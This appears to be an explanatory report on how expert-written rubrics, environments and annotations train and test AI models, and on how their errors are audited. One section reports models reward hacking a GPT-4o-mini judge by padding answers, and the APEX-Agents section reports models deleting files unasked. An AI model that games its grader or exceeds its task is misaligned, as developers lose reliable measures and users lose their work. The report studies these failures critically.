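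Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training and again to score the finished models in their main HealthBench comparison. A model that had only learned to write what this judge scores highly might therefore have appeared to give better medical answers. Their models also improved on a multiple-choice science test, where scores hardly depend on the judge, so some of the gains were real.

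*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, shows that the worry was justified. The researchers again trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had three stronger models recheck the judge's verdicts. In medicine, when the model in training had just begun to get credit for a criterion, all three stronger models rejected that credit 39% of the time early in training and 65% by the end. The reward kept rising while the quality the stronger models could confirm levelled off.

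The judge repeatedly accepted half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or gave credit just for being on the right topic. In the overtime example, such a judge might award the full five points to an answer that mentions timesheets but not messages. A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made these mistakes far less often, and the stronger models rejected only 15–21% of its new medical credits.

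A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric, however. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the better judge with answers from the same model before that training. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

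The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, while only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was missing. A model can earn points for including things by writing more. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that asks for advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by pasting the same sentence under every answer.

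An automated system wrote these rubrics, so the result does not directly test rubrics written by experts. In HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, the share for truth and unwanted content is 22.5%. Physicians seem better at listing dangers, but even their rubrics mostly reward inclusion, and the trained model showed the same pattern on them. The study is also limited because its final judges were language models too, and it ran each training set-up only once. It found a link between longer answers and these criteria but did not prove that one caused the other.

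Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties for particular failures and updating rubrics as the model's behaviour changes. Experts are well placed to help with both. A lawyer who reads answers from the middle of a training run may spot a failure she hadn't imagined when she wrote the rubric, such as the call to the new boss.

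### Simulated offices

Answering single questions is a small part of most professional jobs. A junior banker spends hours opening files, updating a spreadsheet and writing to colleagues. Environments let a model practise this kind of work.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor built 33 simulated projects, which it calls worlds, in banking, consulting and law. A team of professionals took roles such as partner and analyst, with one playing the client, and spent five to ten days carrying out an invented project. They sent emails, did research, and made spreadsheets and slides. The average world has 166 files, and the model can use nine applications, including mail, a calendar and a spreadsheet program. Web search is off, so every task has to be possible with the files provided.

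Experts then wrote 480 tasks that depend on these files. In one, an AI model must calculate the price–earnings ratio of the company Kenvue. This takes a single division, but the AI model must first find the right share price in a valuation model and the right earnings figure in the annual accounts. For each task, the experts also wrote a rubric, with about four criteria on average, and a gold output, which is a complete correct result. The 256 experts who contributed had nearly 13 years of experience on average.

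Experts who had not worked on the tasks tested 96 of them by doing them from scratch. They found minor problems in about a tenth, and Mercor made the same fixes elsewhere in the set. Only 11 of the judge model's 747 verdicts differed from those of human graders. Narrow criteria, such as a number or a named clause, are much easier to judge than general quality.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time but met 39.5% of the criteria on average. Vidgen and colleagues note that the share of criteria met may be more useful for training. If a model fails every attempt, pass-or-fail scoring gives them all 0, while the share of criteria met still shows which attempt came closest.

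An environment's rubric can also be incomplete. In 36 of the 30,720 test runs, models deleted files without being asked to. A model that delivered a perfect spreadsheet but deleted the client's correspondence could pass a rubric that lists only what the finished work must contain.

Mercor appears to build far more worlds than it publishes. The Verge's feature about Katya, the writer who thought Mercor's advertisement was a scam, mentions a team whose name included "world No. 133" in management consulting, while the public test has only 11 consulting worlds. The feature also describes teams that simulated companies for clients they couldn't identify. One worker recalled spending 16 hours a day for several days producing documents for an invented mining company that was considering a move into data centres. Another team then used those documents to write "stumpers", tasks that the client's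 model would fail, along with new rubrics and gold outputs.

Mercor's simpler test, APEX, gives models 400 tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine, with the source documents attached and no simulated office. It reports the share of criteria they meet. Its 137 experts had to pass an interview and a paid test of their ability to write prompts and rubrics. The latest APEX figures in the table come from Mercor's website on 22 November 2026.

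| Project | What it is for | Best result at publication | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Evaluation | GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians (2025) | GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional (2026) |
| GDPval | Evaluation | 47.6% equal to or better than an expert's work (2025) | 70.9%, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
| APEX, extended version | Evaluation | 67.0% (late 2025) | 81.1%, Gemini 4 Argon |
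| APEX-Agents | Evaluation in environments | 24.0% (January 2026) | 84.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Training method | 35.9% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts (2025) | No later figure |

Part of the rise from 24.0% to 84.2% in ten months may not reflect general ability. Mercor published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their rubrics and gold outputs, so later models may have trained on them. Mercor also seems to have changed the tasks or the method, because the margin of error on its website, 4.3 points either way, is wider than January's method would give for 480 tasks. Scores rose more slowly on APEX, whose tasks are secret. The best score on APEX-SWE, Mercor's separate software engineering test, is 67.6%.

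### Which jobs have tests

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests with the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and their tasks. A language model matched the tests' prompts to the list, and a task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it. By this measure the tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and reach 208 of 923 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

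Mercor sells the tests and training data that would fill these gaps, so it gains if customers think the gaps are large. Its choices about what to include also lower the count. The map leaves out tests that the best models have nearly solved. It also leaves out tests that only ask for advice, which would exclude HealthBench. It limits the number of tests per field and lists manual jobs that no office simulation could cover. Mercor calls the results provisional and says that an incomplete list of tests makes coverage look too low.

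The pattern within office work is more convincing than the total. The tests cover lawyers' tasks heavily but legal secretaries' tasks very little, even though AI could affect both. OpenAI was similarly selective with GDPval, choosing the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each sector. Developers may therefore know much less about how their models perform in smaller and lower-paid occupations.

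### Who owns what an expert knows

Experts learn their jobs partly from their employers, who may not want AI developers to have that knowledge. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (Zeff, 2025) quotes Mercor's chief executive, Foody, on this problem. He said that a bank such as Goldman Sachs has little reason to hand over data that would let a model automate its business, so laboratories hire former employees of such companies instead.

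Foody argues that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. There is a good case for this, since an accountant who changes firms takes her skills with her and may also teach a class or write a textbook. But an accountant who joins a competitor helps one company, while a model trained on her former firm's methods could make them available to all its competitors at once. Employers can also protect trade secrets and hold staff to confidentiality agreements after they leave. An expert who explains how banks generally value a company is probably safe, but one who reproduces her old bank's unpublished pricing formula may not be, even if she does it from memory.

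Documents are a clearer case. Mercor tells contractors not to upload files from a former workplace, but Foody conceded to Zeff that with so many contractors, violations could happen. Some contractors still have their day jobs. Mercor also advertised for startup founders or technical chiefs who could authorize access to their company's code. This differs from a former employee taking a copy, provided the founder or technical chief has the authority to share the code.

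According to a January 2026 WIRED report, relayed in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, OpenAI went further and, with Handshake, asked contractors for real work from past and current jobs, along with the request that had led to it. The companies wanted the actual files, such as presentations, spreadsheets and code, not summaries. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first and gave them a tool called Superstar Scrubbing to help.

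*OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) reports that an intellectual property lawyer said OpenAI was "putting itself at great risk". The approach relies on each contractor to recognize what is confidential, but a consultant may not know which figures in an old slide deck her client considers secret. Under American law, an employer also generally holds the copyright in documents that employees write as part of their jobs, and deleting the client's name from a spreadsheet doesn't change who owns it.

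Building a project from scratch avoids much of this risk. In 22 of the 33 APEX-Agents worlds, every company is fictional and the experts made the files for the simulation. A former employer could hardly claim to own those files, but the spreadsheets might still use its method of valuing companies.

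## How the quality of expert work is controlled

Suppose a pharmacist writes a training question that asks for a single dose of paracetamol for a child who weighs 20 kilograms, at 15 milligrams per kilogram. Her reference answer should be 300 milligrams. If she types 3,000 by mistake, training will reward a model for recommending ten times the right dose. Her licence is good evidence that she can do the calculation, but not that she did it correctly this time.

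For questions with a single right answer, quality means correctness. Qualified people also disagree about questions without one, but that is a different problem. Correctness is hard to measure because a developer that already had all the right answers wouldn't need the experts. Vendors and developers therefore rely on several indirect checks, each of which misses certain mistakes.

### Gold items and independent solutions

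A gold item is a task whose answer the vendor already trusts, mixed in with ordinary tasks so that annotators don't know when they are being tested. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Surge AI tests applicants on work that resembles the job, then monitors the people it accepts with hidden quizzes, manual review and machine-learning algorithms. Its chief executive, Edwin Chen, has called its quality controls and technical expertise the secret of its success. As with most vendors, outsiders have no error rates to judge that claim by.

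A small number of gold items gives a poor estimate of an annotator's accuracy. Suppose a vendor gives each annotator 20 gold items and requires at least 18 right answers. An annotator who is right 90% of the time will fail about 32% of the time, while one who is right only 70% of the time will pass about 4% of the time. Using 200 gold items would separate the two much better, but the vendor would have to pay specialists for 200 answers it already has.

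The gold answer can also be wrong. If the pharmacist's 3,000 became a gold answer, every careful pharmacist would lose a mark for writing 300, and the vendor might drop some of its best people. Gold items also tend to be easy, because those are the ones whose answers a vendor can trust, so a perfect score is weak evidence that an annotator can handle the hard cases the customer is paying for. Annotators who talk to each other can also work out which items keep coming back.

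Another check is to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the reference answer. Suppose a second pharmacist answers 1,200 milligrams instead of 300. Both calculated correctly, but the first was thinking of a single dose and the second of a whole day, so the question needs the words "at one time". A reviewer who saw the answer 300 before reading the question would probably have checked only the multiplication and missed the ambiguity.

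But if both pharmacists happen to assume a single dose, the ambiguity goes unnoticed. The method is also slow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem in that collection takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest ones take days, so a second solution can take about as long as the first. Most projects have time to do this only for a sample, as Mercor did when it had experts redo 96 of its 480 APEX-Agents tasks.

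### Measuring agreement

Judging an answer is quicker than solving a problem, so vendors can often have several annotators judge the same answers and measure how often they agree. The raw agreement rate is misleading because people sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two chemists judge 100 model answers. Both mark 60 as correct and both mark 20 as incorrect. They disagree on the other 20, with each accepting ten that the other rejects. They agree on 80 of the 100 answers, so their raw agreement rate is 0.80.

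Each chemist marked 70 answers as correct and 30 as incorrect. If they had handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have said "correct" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the answers and "incorrect" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

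A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is rare. If the two chemists both accept 90 of 100 answers, and each rejects five that the other accepts, their raw agreement is 0.90. But the agreement expected by chance is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. The low kappa is appropriate because the chemists never agreed that an answer was faulty.

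Kappa still doesn't measure correctness. Two chemists who learned the same outdated rule will agree every time it comes up, and both will be wrong. Low agreement on questions with a right answer does mean that someone is wrong, because opposite verdicts can't both be true.

### What voting can and can't fix

The simplest way to resolve disagreement between annotators is to take the majority answer. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 6.4% + 28.8%, or about 35%, which is less accurate than a single annotator.

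| Number of annotators | Majority verdict, each right 80% | Each right 60% | Each right 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% | 25% |

When there are only two possible verdicts, people who are right 40% of the time are doing worse than chance, which means something is misleading them. A fluent proof with a false ninth step can do this to readers who can't follow the argument and accept it because the prose is confident and the notation familiar. On such items, adding more non-experts to a vote makes the result worse. Even where non-experts do a little better than chance, one expert who is right 80% of the time is more accurate than a majority vote of eleven people who are each right 60% of the time.

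Matching answers are stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, as when the answer is a long number. People who make unrelated mistakes rarely reach the same wrong number, so two matching answers are good evidence even if each person is right less than half the time. But a question with a common trap leads people to the same wrong answer.

All the figures in the table hold only if annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose a tenth of the items mislead every annotator, and each annotator is right about 89% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three is now right 87% of the time instead of 90%. Even with a thousand annotators, the majority could not be right more than 90% of the time, because it would always be wrong on the misleading items.

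Google's GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts labelled by emotion, seems to contain shared errors of this kind. Contrary Research recounts that Google had workers in India label the posts, and that Surge relabelled them in 2022 with people who knew American internet culture. Surge judged 30% of the original labels severely wrong. It sells labelling, so it had an interest in finding a high figure, and emotions are partly a matter of interpretation. But some errors are fairly clear, such as the label "love" for a sarcastic post about cold McDonald's. A second annotator who missed the sarcasm would have confirmed that label.

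### Weighting annotators by reliability

In a simple vote, a specialist counts for no more than a beginner. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common way to change this for preference comparisons, which adds a reliability number β for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

When A's true score is one point higher, an annotator with β = 1 picks A the usual 73% of the time. One with β = 3 picks A 95% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. An annotator with a negative β tends to pick the worse answer.

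These β values change how much each comparison affects the reward model. When the model scores two answers equally, the slope of the loss is β/2, so a comparison from the β = 3 annotator moves the scores 15 times as strongly as one from the β = 0.2 annotator. The scale of β is arbitrary, because doubling every β and halving every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so someone must set it, for instance by making the average β equal 1.

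A single β per annotator is also too crude for experts, because a cardiologist may be excellent on heart drugs and mediocre on skin rashes. Liu, Shi and Sun point to newer methods that let β vary with the type of question or the annotator's background. Other methods use the estimates to choose which comparison to collect next and whom to ask. Other things being equal, a comparison that the reward model predicts with 95% confidence provides about a fifth as much information as an evenly balanced one, so the cardiologist's time is better spent on less predictable comparisons.

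In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate annotators' reliability without an answer key, using the pattern of agreement between them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge thousands of proofs. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of them, Ana and Carla on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 56%. If their mistakes are independent and each is as likely to accept a wrong proof as to reject a correct one, these rates fit accuracies of 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Carla. For example, Ana and Ben would both be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the proofs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they would agree on 74%.

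The full method starts by treating the majority verdicts as provisional answers and using them to estimate how often each annotator wrongly accepts a proof and how often they wrongly reject one. It then recounts the votes, giving accurate annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The weights can be very unequal. If right and wrong proofs are equally common, an annotator who is right 95% of the time should outvote seven independent annotators who are each right 60% of the time, but not eight.

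The three agreement rates in the example would be the same if Ana were right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Carla 40%. The verdicts alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the method has to assume that most annotators are right more often than not. That assumption is usually safe on easy items, but on a set of misleading proofs judged mostly by non-experts, the method could give the one expert the lowest weight because she keeps disagreeing with the others. A few gold items from the hardest part of the set would help catch this.

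### Reviewers, adjudicators and models

In a tiered project, a reviewer checks the annotators' work, and a more senior reviewer checks some or all of what the first reviewer approved. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are faulty and each tier catches 60% of the faulty questions it checks. One tier would leave eight faulty questions, and two would leave about three. But the faults that the first reviewer misses are mostly subtle, so the second may catch far fewer than 60% of them. Each reviewer may also work less carefully because someone else is checking.

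Reviewers often have too little time. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of expert review, but reviewers didn't have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. A reviewer can notice that a question is vague in that time, but can rarely discover that an answer in research-level chemistry is wrong.

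When annotators or reviewers disagree, an adjudicator, usually a more senior expert, decides. This reserves the most expensive experts for disputed items, but items on which everyone made the same mistake never reach them. They may also know less about a narrow subject than the people they overrule.

Models can also help check items. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba used human and model checks to re-examine Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models also made eight attempts at each question, and the team compared their answers with the reference answer. Internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and kept an item unchanged only if the question and the answer both seemed sound. When an item was faulty but repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed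 repairs, and the internal reviewers chose between them or combined them, changing as little as possible. They labelled an item "uncertain" if they couldn't settle whether it was valid.

The models' attempts are useful because they cost little and help identify suspicious items. If several models keep reaching the same answer and it differs from the reference, an expert should look again. But models can share a mistake, as the proof graders in Nvidia's olympiad system did, and a reviewer who sees ten matching model answers may trust them too much. If the models make the same mistake as the question's author, their answers match the reference, so nobody rechecks the item.

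### How often expert-made material was wrong

Developers keep their training data private, so the best public evidence on errors comes from audits of tests. These audits found high error rates, but interpreting a rate requires knowing which items the auditors checked.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from public code repositories. A model has to fix a reported bug, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and filtering out the bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

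OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed. Faulty tests are one cause of such failures, so the 59.4% rate is not an estimate for the whole set. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 82 out of 500, or about 16%. Even this minimum is high for a set in which three engineers had approved every problem.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One hidden test tries to load a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. An engineer who reads the description next to the original fix can easily miss both faults, because that fix passes. They are much easier to find by running the tests on correct solutions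 written by other people or by models.

Faulty tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an edit_only parameter that the problem description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI recommended switching to a similar test, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and escalated their disagreements, and this process identified 249 as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate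 that about 30% of the whole set is broken.

The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the number of broken tasks could be higher. Broken tasks don't always lower scores. The best models had reached 80.3%, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can only score that high by passing at least a third of the broken ones.

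Engineers wrote each of the original tests in both sets to check one particular change to their own software project, not to serve as an exam question. FrontierMath is a better test of paid expert work, because mathematicians wrote its problems as exam questions and other mathematicians vetted them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and human reviewers followed up. On 12 June Epoch released a new version with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed, a total of 42%. The share corrected or removed was about 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in Tier 4, but Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and under 2% of the others.

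Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". After the corrections, every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed much the same. The old version therefore ranked the models fairly well by mathematical ability, but understated how good they all were. Such errors are more harmful in training, because wrong reference answers penalize correct solutions.

Many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam probably come from the way its organizers chose questions. They accepted a question only if leading models failed to answer it, and models nearly always fail when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong reference answers, and models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. The rule rejects 855 sound questions and keeps 95, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. About a third of the questions in the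 finished test have wrong answers, although the specialists made mistakes in only 5% of those they submitted. The same thing can happen in any project that pays experts for questions the customer's model gets wrong, such as the "stumpers" that Mercor's contractors wrote.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that FutureHouse checked 321 questions using its own open-source literature-search agent and independent specialists. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only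 a handful of atoms of it, it may well be a solid, and published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

Because the agent helped to decide which answers the literature contradicted, some of its own mistakes may have entered the count. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The exam's organizers responded with their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts have to object before a question counts as wrong. Scale AI also offered the public a bounty for reporting serious errors, which is a useful check but works only for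 material that outsiders can read.

The Alibaba team reviewed all 2,500 questions, keeping 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. A revision could affect the question, the answer or the explanation, so a revised item did not necessarily have a wrong official answer. The uncertain group also included items from fields where correctness is hard to establish, even when nobody had found a specific fault. On the corrected exam, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they would make up between a sixth and a third of the exam. As evidence that the revisions worked, Zhai and colleagues cite a strong association between how confident the models were and whether the original question or answer contained an error. The higher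 scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because models' answers had helped reviewers identify what to revise.

| Material | Items the auditors examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | 82 faulty |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by an automatic filter | 200 broken by one review, 249 by the other |
| FrontierMath | The whole collection of 350, with AI help | 147 corrected or removed |
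| Humanity's Last Exam (FutureHouse) | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | About 30% contradicted by published research |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Alibaba) | All 2,500 questions | 668 unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

These rates may not apply to training data. Test questions are unusually hard, which leads to more mistakes, and a question that models keep failing is more likely to be faulty than one they get right. On the other hand, thousands of researchers look at a well-known test, while a private dataset may go unchecked after the customer accepts it. A developer can still find suspect problems during its own training runs, such as one that a model always fails even though it solves nearly every other problem of that type.

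### Annotators who secretly use AI

An annotator can paste a task into a chatbot and submit its answer. According to Mint, Mercor's spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, but she did not say how many. Such a count would understate the practice because it would leave out those who weren't caught.

Secret AI use damages the other controls. A chatbot will answer most easy gold items correctly, so an annotator who relies on one passes. If three annotators consult the same chatbot, their judgments are no longer independent, and their high kappa reflects the chatbot's consistency. The developer has then paid expert rates for AI feedback that it could have generated itself for pennies. The chatbot may also come from the same family as the model in training and share the weaknesses that the developer hired people to find.

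AI use is easier to manage when annotators are open about it, as some of the HealthBench physicians were. A vendor that knows which answers began as model drafts can check those more carefully or make sure that different annotators use different models.

Vendors have a few ways to detect hidden chatbot use. Time-tracking software may record a chatbot open in another window, but not one used on a phone. A better sign is a run of unusual mistakes that match a particular model's. Vendors can test for this by planting gold items that popular chatbots get wrong and competent specialists get right, though they have to keep replacing these items as the chatbots improve.

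Programs that try to detect machine-written text are riskier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators secretly use AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 80 people who used AI and 45 who didn't, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. A vendor that closed every flagged account would lose 45 honest experts, some perhaps flagged only because they write tidy, formal prose.

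### False identities and traded accounts

Some applicants invent a degree or use someone else's licence. A vendor can detect a false or borrowed medical licence fairly easily by checking it against a public register and comparing the applicant's face with an identity document. Less formal claims, such as ten years' experience in pricing insurance, are harder to check. A good entry test helps with these, unless the applicant uses a chatbot to answer it.

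Traded accounts get around all of these checks, because a qualified person passes them and somebody else does the work. AlgorithmWatch investigated sellers of European Outlier accounts, so there is a market, but the sellers' advertisements don't show how many accounts are traded or how many buyers do expert work. Outlier's repeated face checks suggest that Scale AI takes the problem seriously, but an account's owner can pass a face check and then hand over the laptop or the login.

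One person may also run several accounts. When a project pays three people to judge each answer, someone who controls two of the three accounts decides every majority vote, and the vendor sees high agreement. Shared mistakes can reveal this. Two independent experts who are each right 90% of the time should both be wrong on only about 1% of items. If two accounts are both wrong on 8%, either the same person runs them or their owners have a misconception in common.

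A sudden change in accuracy is the best clue that an account has a new user. If accuracy on a cardiologist's account drops from 18 of every 20 gold items to 12, the vendor should find out why. She may be tired or bored, or she may have sold the account. In any case, the account's recent work needs checking, but the vendor will notice the drop only if it keeps giving gold items to people who passed the entry test long ago.

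## When qualified experts disagree

Some disagreements between experts come from an error, such as a mistyped paracetamol dose, and end when someone points it out. Others come from an ambiguous question and end when someone rewords it. A principled disagreement remains even when there is no error and the question is clear. For example, two psychiatrists may understand a question in the same way and know the same research, yet score a chatbot's reply to a despairing user differently because one cares most that the reply does no harm and the other that the user keeps talking.

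Scores alone rarely show why annotators disagree. Random slips favour neither annotator in the long run, while ambiguity tends to cause disagreement on particular questions. Principled disagreement and long-held misconceptions both put the same people on the same sides repeatedly, so someone has to ask the annotators for their reasons to tell the two apart.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

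For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists score 360 replies from AI models to invented users, then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. The messages covered conditions from ADHD to psychosis at three levels of severity, and some described symptoms more openly than others. In one of the less open messages, a drinker says only that his after-work routine has become more elaborate, that mornings are bad and that his wife has been giving him looks.

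The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scoring scales and discussing practice cases. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each reply. Each scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with a written description of each score. That produced 1,080 annotations, or 8,640 scores.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. A value of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. All eight factors fell below 0.40. In the table, 5 is the best score on every factor, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm.

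| Factor | Reliability of a single rater | Average score, A | Average score, B | Average score, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries (being clear about an AI's limits) | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
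| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues emphasize that the psychiatrists disagreed most where a mistake could be fatal. Scores for replies about suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores. The average was 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 5 give an average distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every topic. They disagreed very slightly more about hallucinations than about suicide (0.602 against 0.598), but the six most disputed replies were all about suicide or self-harm.

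In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't, even if they did little good. B worried about replies so cold or generic that the user would close the chat and not try again. C thought the same words might suit one cultural community and be completely wrong for another, and that a model has almost no information about the user's circumstances.

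These approaches led to very different scores for boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C explained that a high score required the model to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

### A clash of philosophies or an unclear scale?

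Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training in the scales would not have removed the disagreement, because A or C would have had to give up a defensible view of what an AI owes its users. The interviews support this conclusion, but the wording of the scale probably added to the disagreement. A reply scores 2 for boundaries if it has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor and avoids diagnosis, but never mentions being an AI, fits half of each description.

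The researchers could instead have asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the reply says it comes from an AI, and whether it refers the user to a professional. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on nearly all the answers. They might still have disagreed about how much a missing reminder matters, but only that disagreement would be principled.

The researchers also overstate how well the harm scores fit their account of C. Under their rubric a high score means little harm, so C's high scores show that C was the most relaxed of the three about danger, though strict about empathy and disclaimers. The researchers instead treat those scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, and describe a single outlook in which the replies were both harmful and inadequate.

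Some of the measured disagreement would matter little in training. A's scores were about half a point higher than C's overall, which lowers the reliability figures. But if A had scored every reply half a point higher than C did, the two would still rank the replies in the same order, and a reward model would learn the same thing from both. Reliability also falls when the replies are similar, just as kappa falls when one verdict is rare. The average harm scores are mostly above 4, so there may have been few dangerous replies to tell apart.

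The study's main limitation is that it had only three raters. Each philosophy was represented by one psychiatrist, so the effect of the philosophy can't be separated from the effect of the person. The three also differed in specialty and had between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience, and all of them trained in the United States. They explained their scores after giving them, so some explanations may be tidier than their actual reasoning. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. The result shows that trained experts can disagree this much after careful preparation, but three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists usually disagree.

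### Agreement among other clinicians

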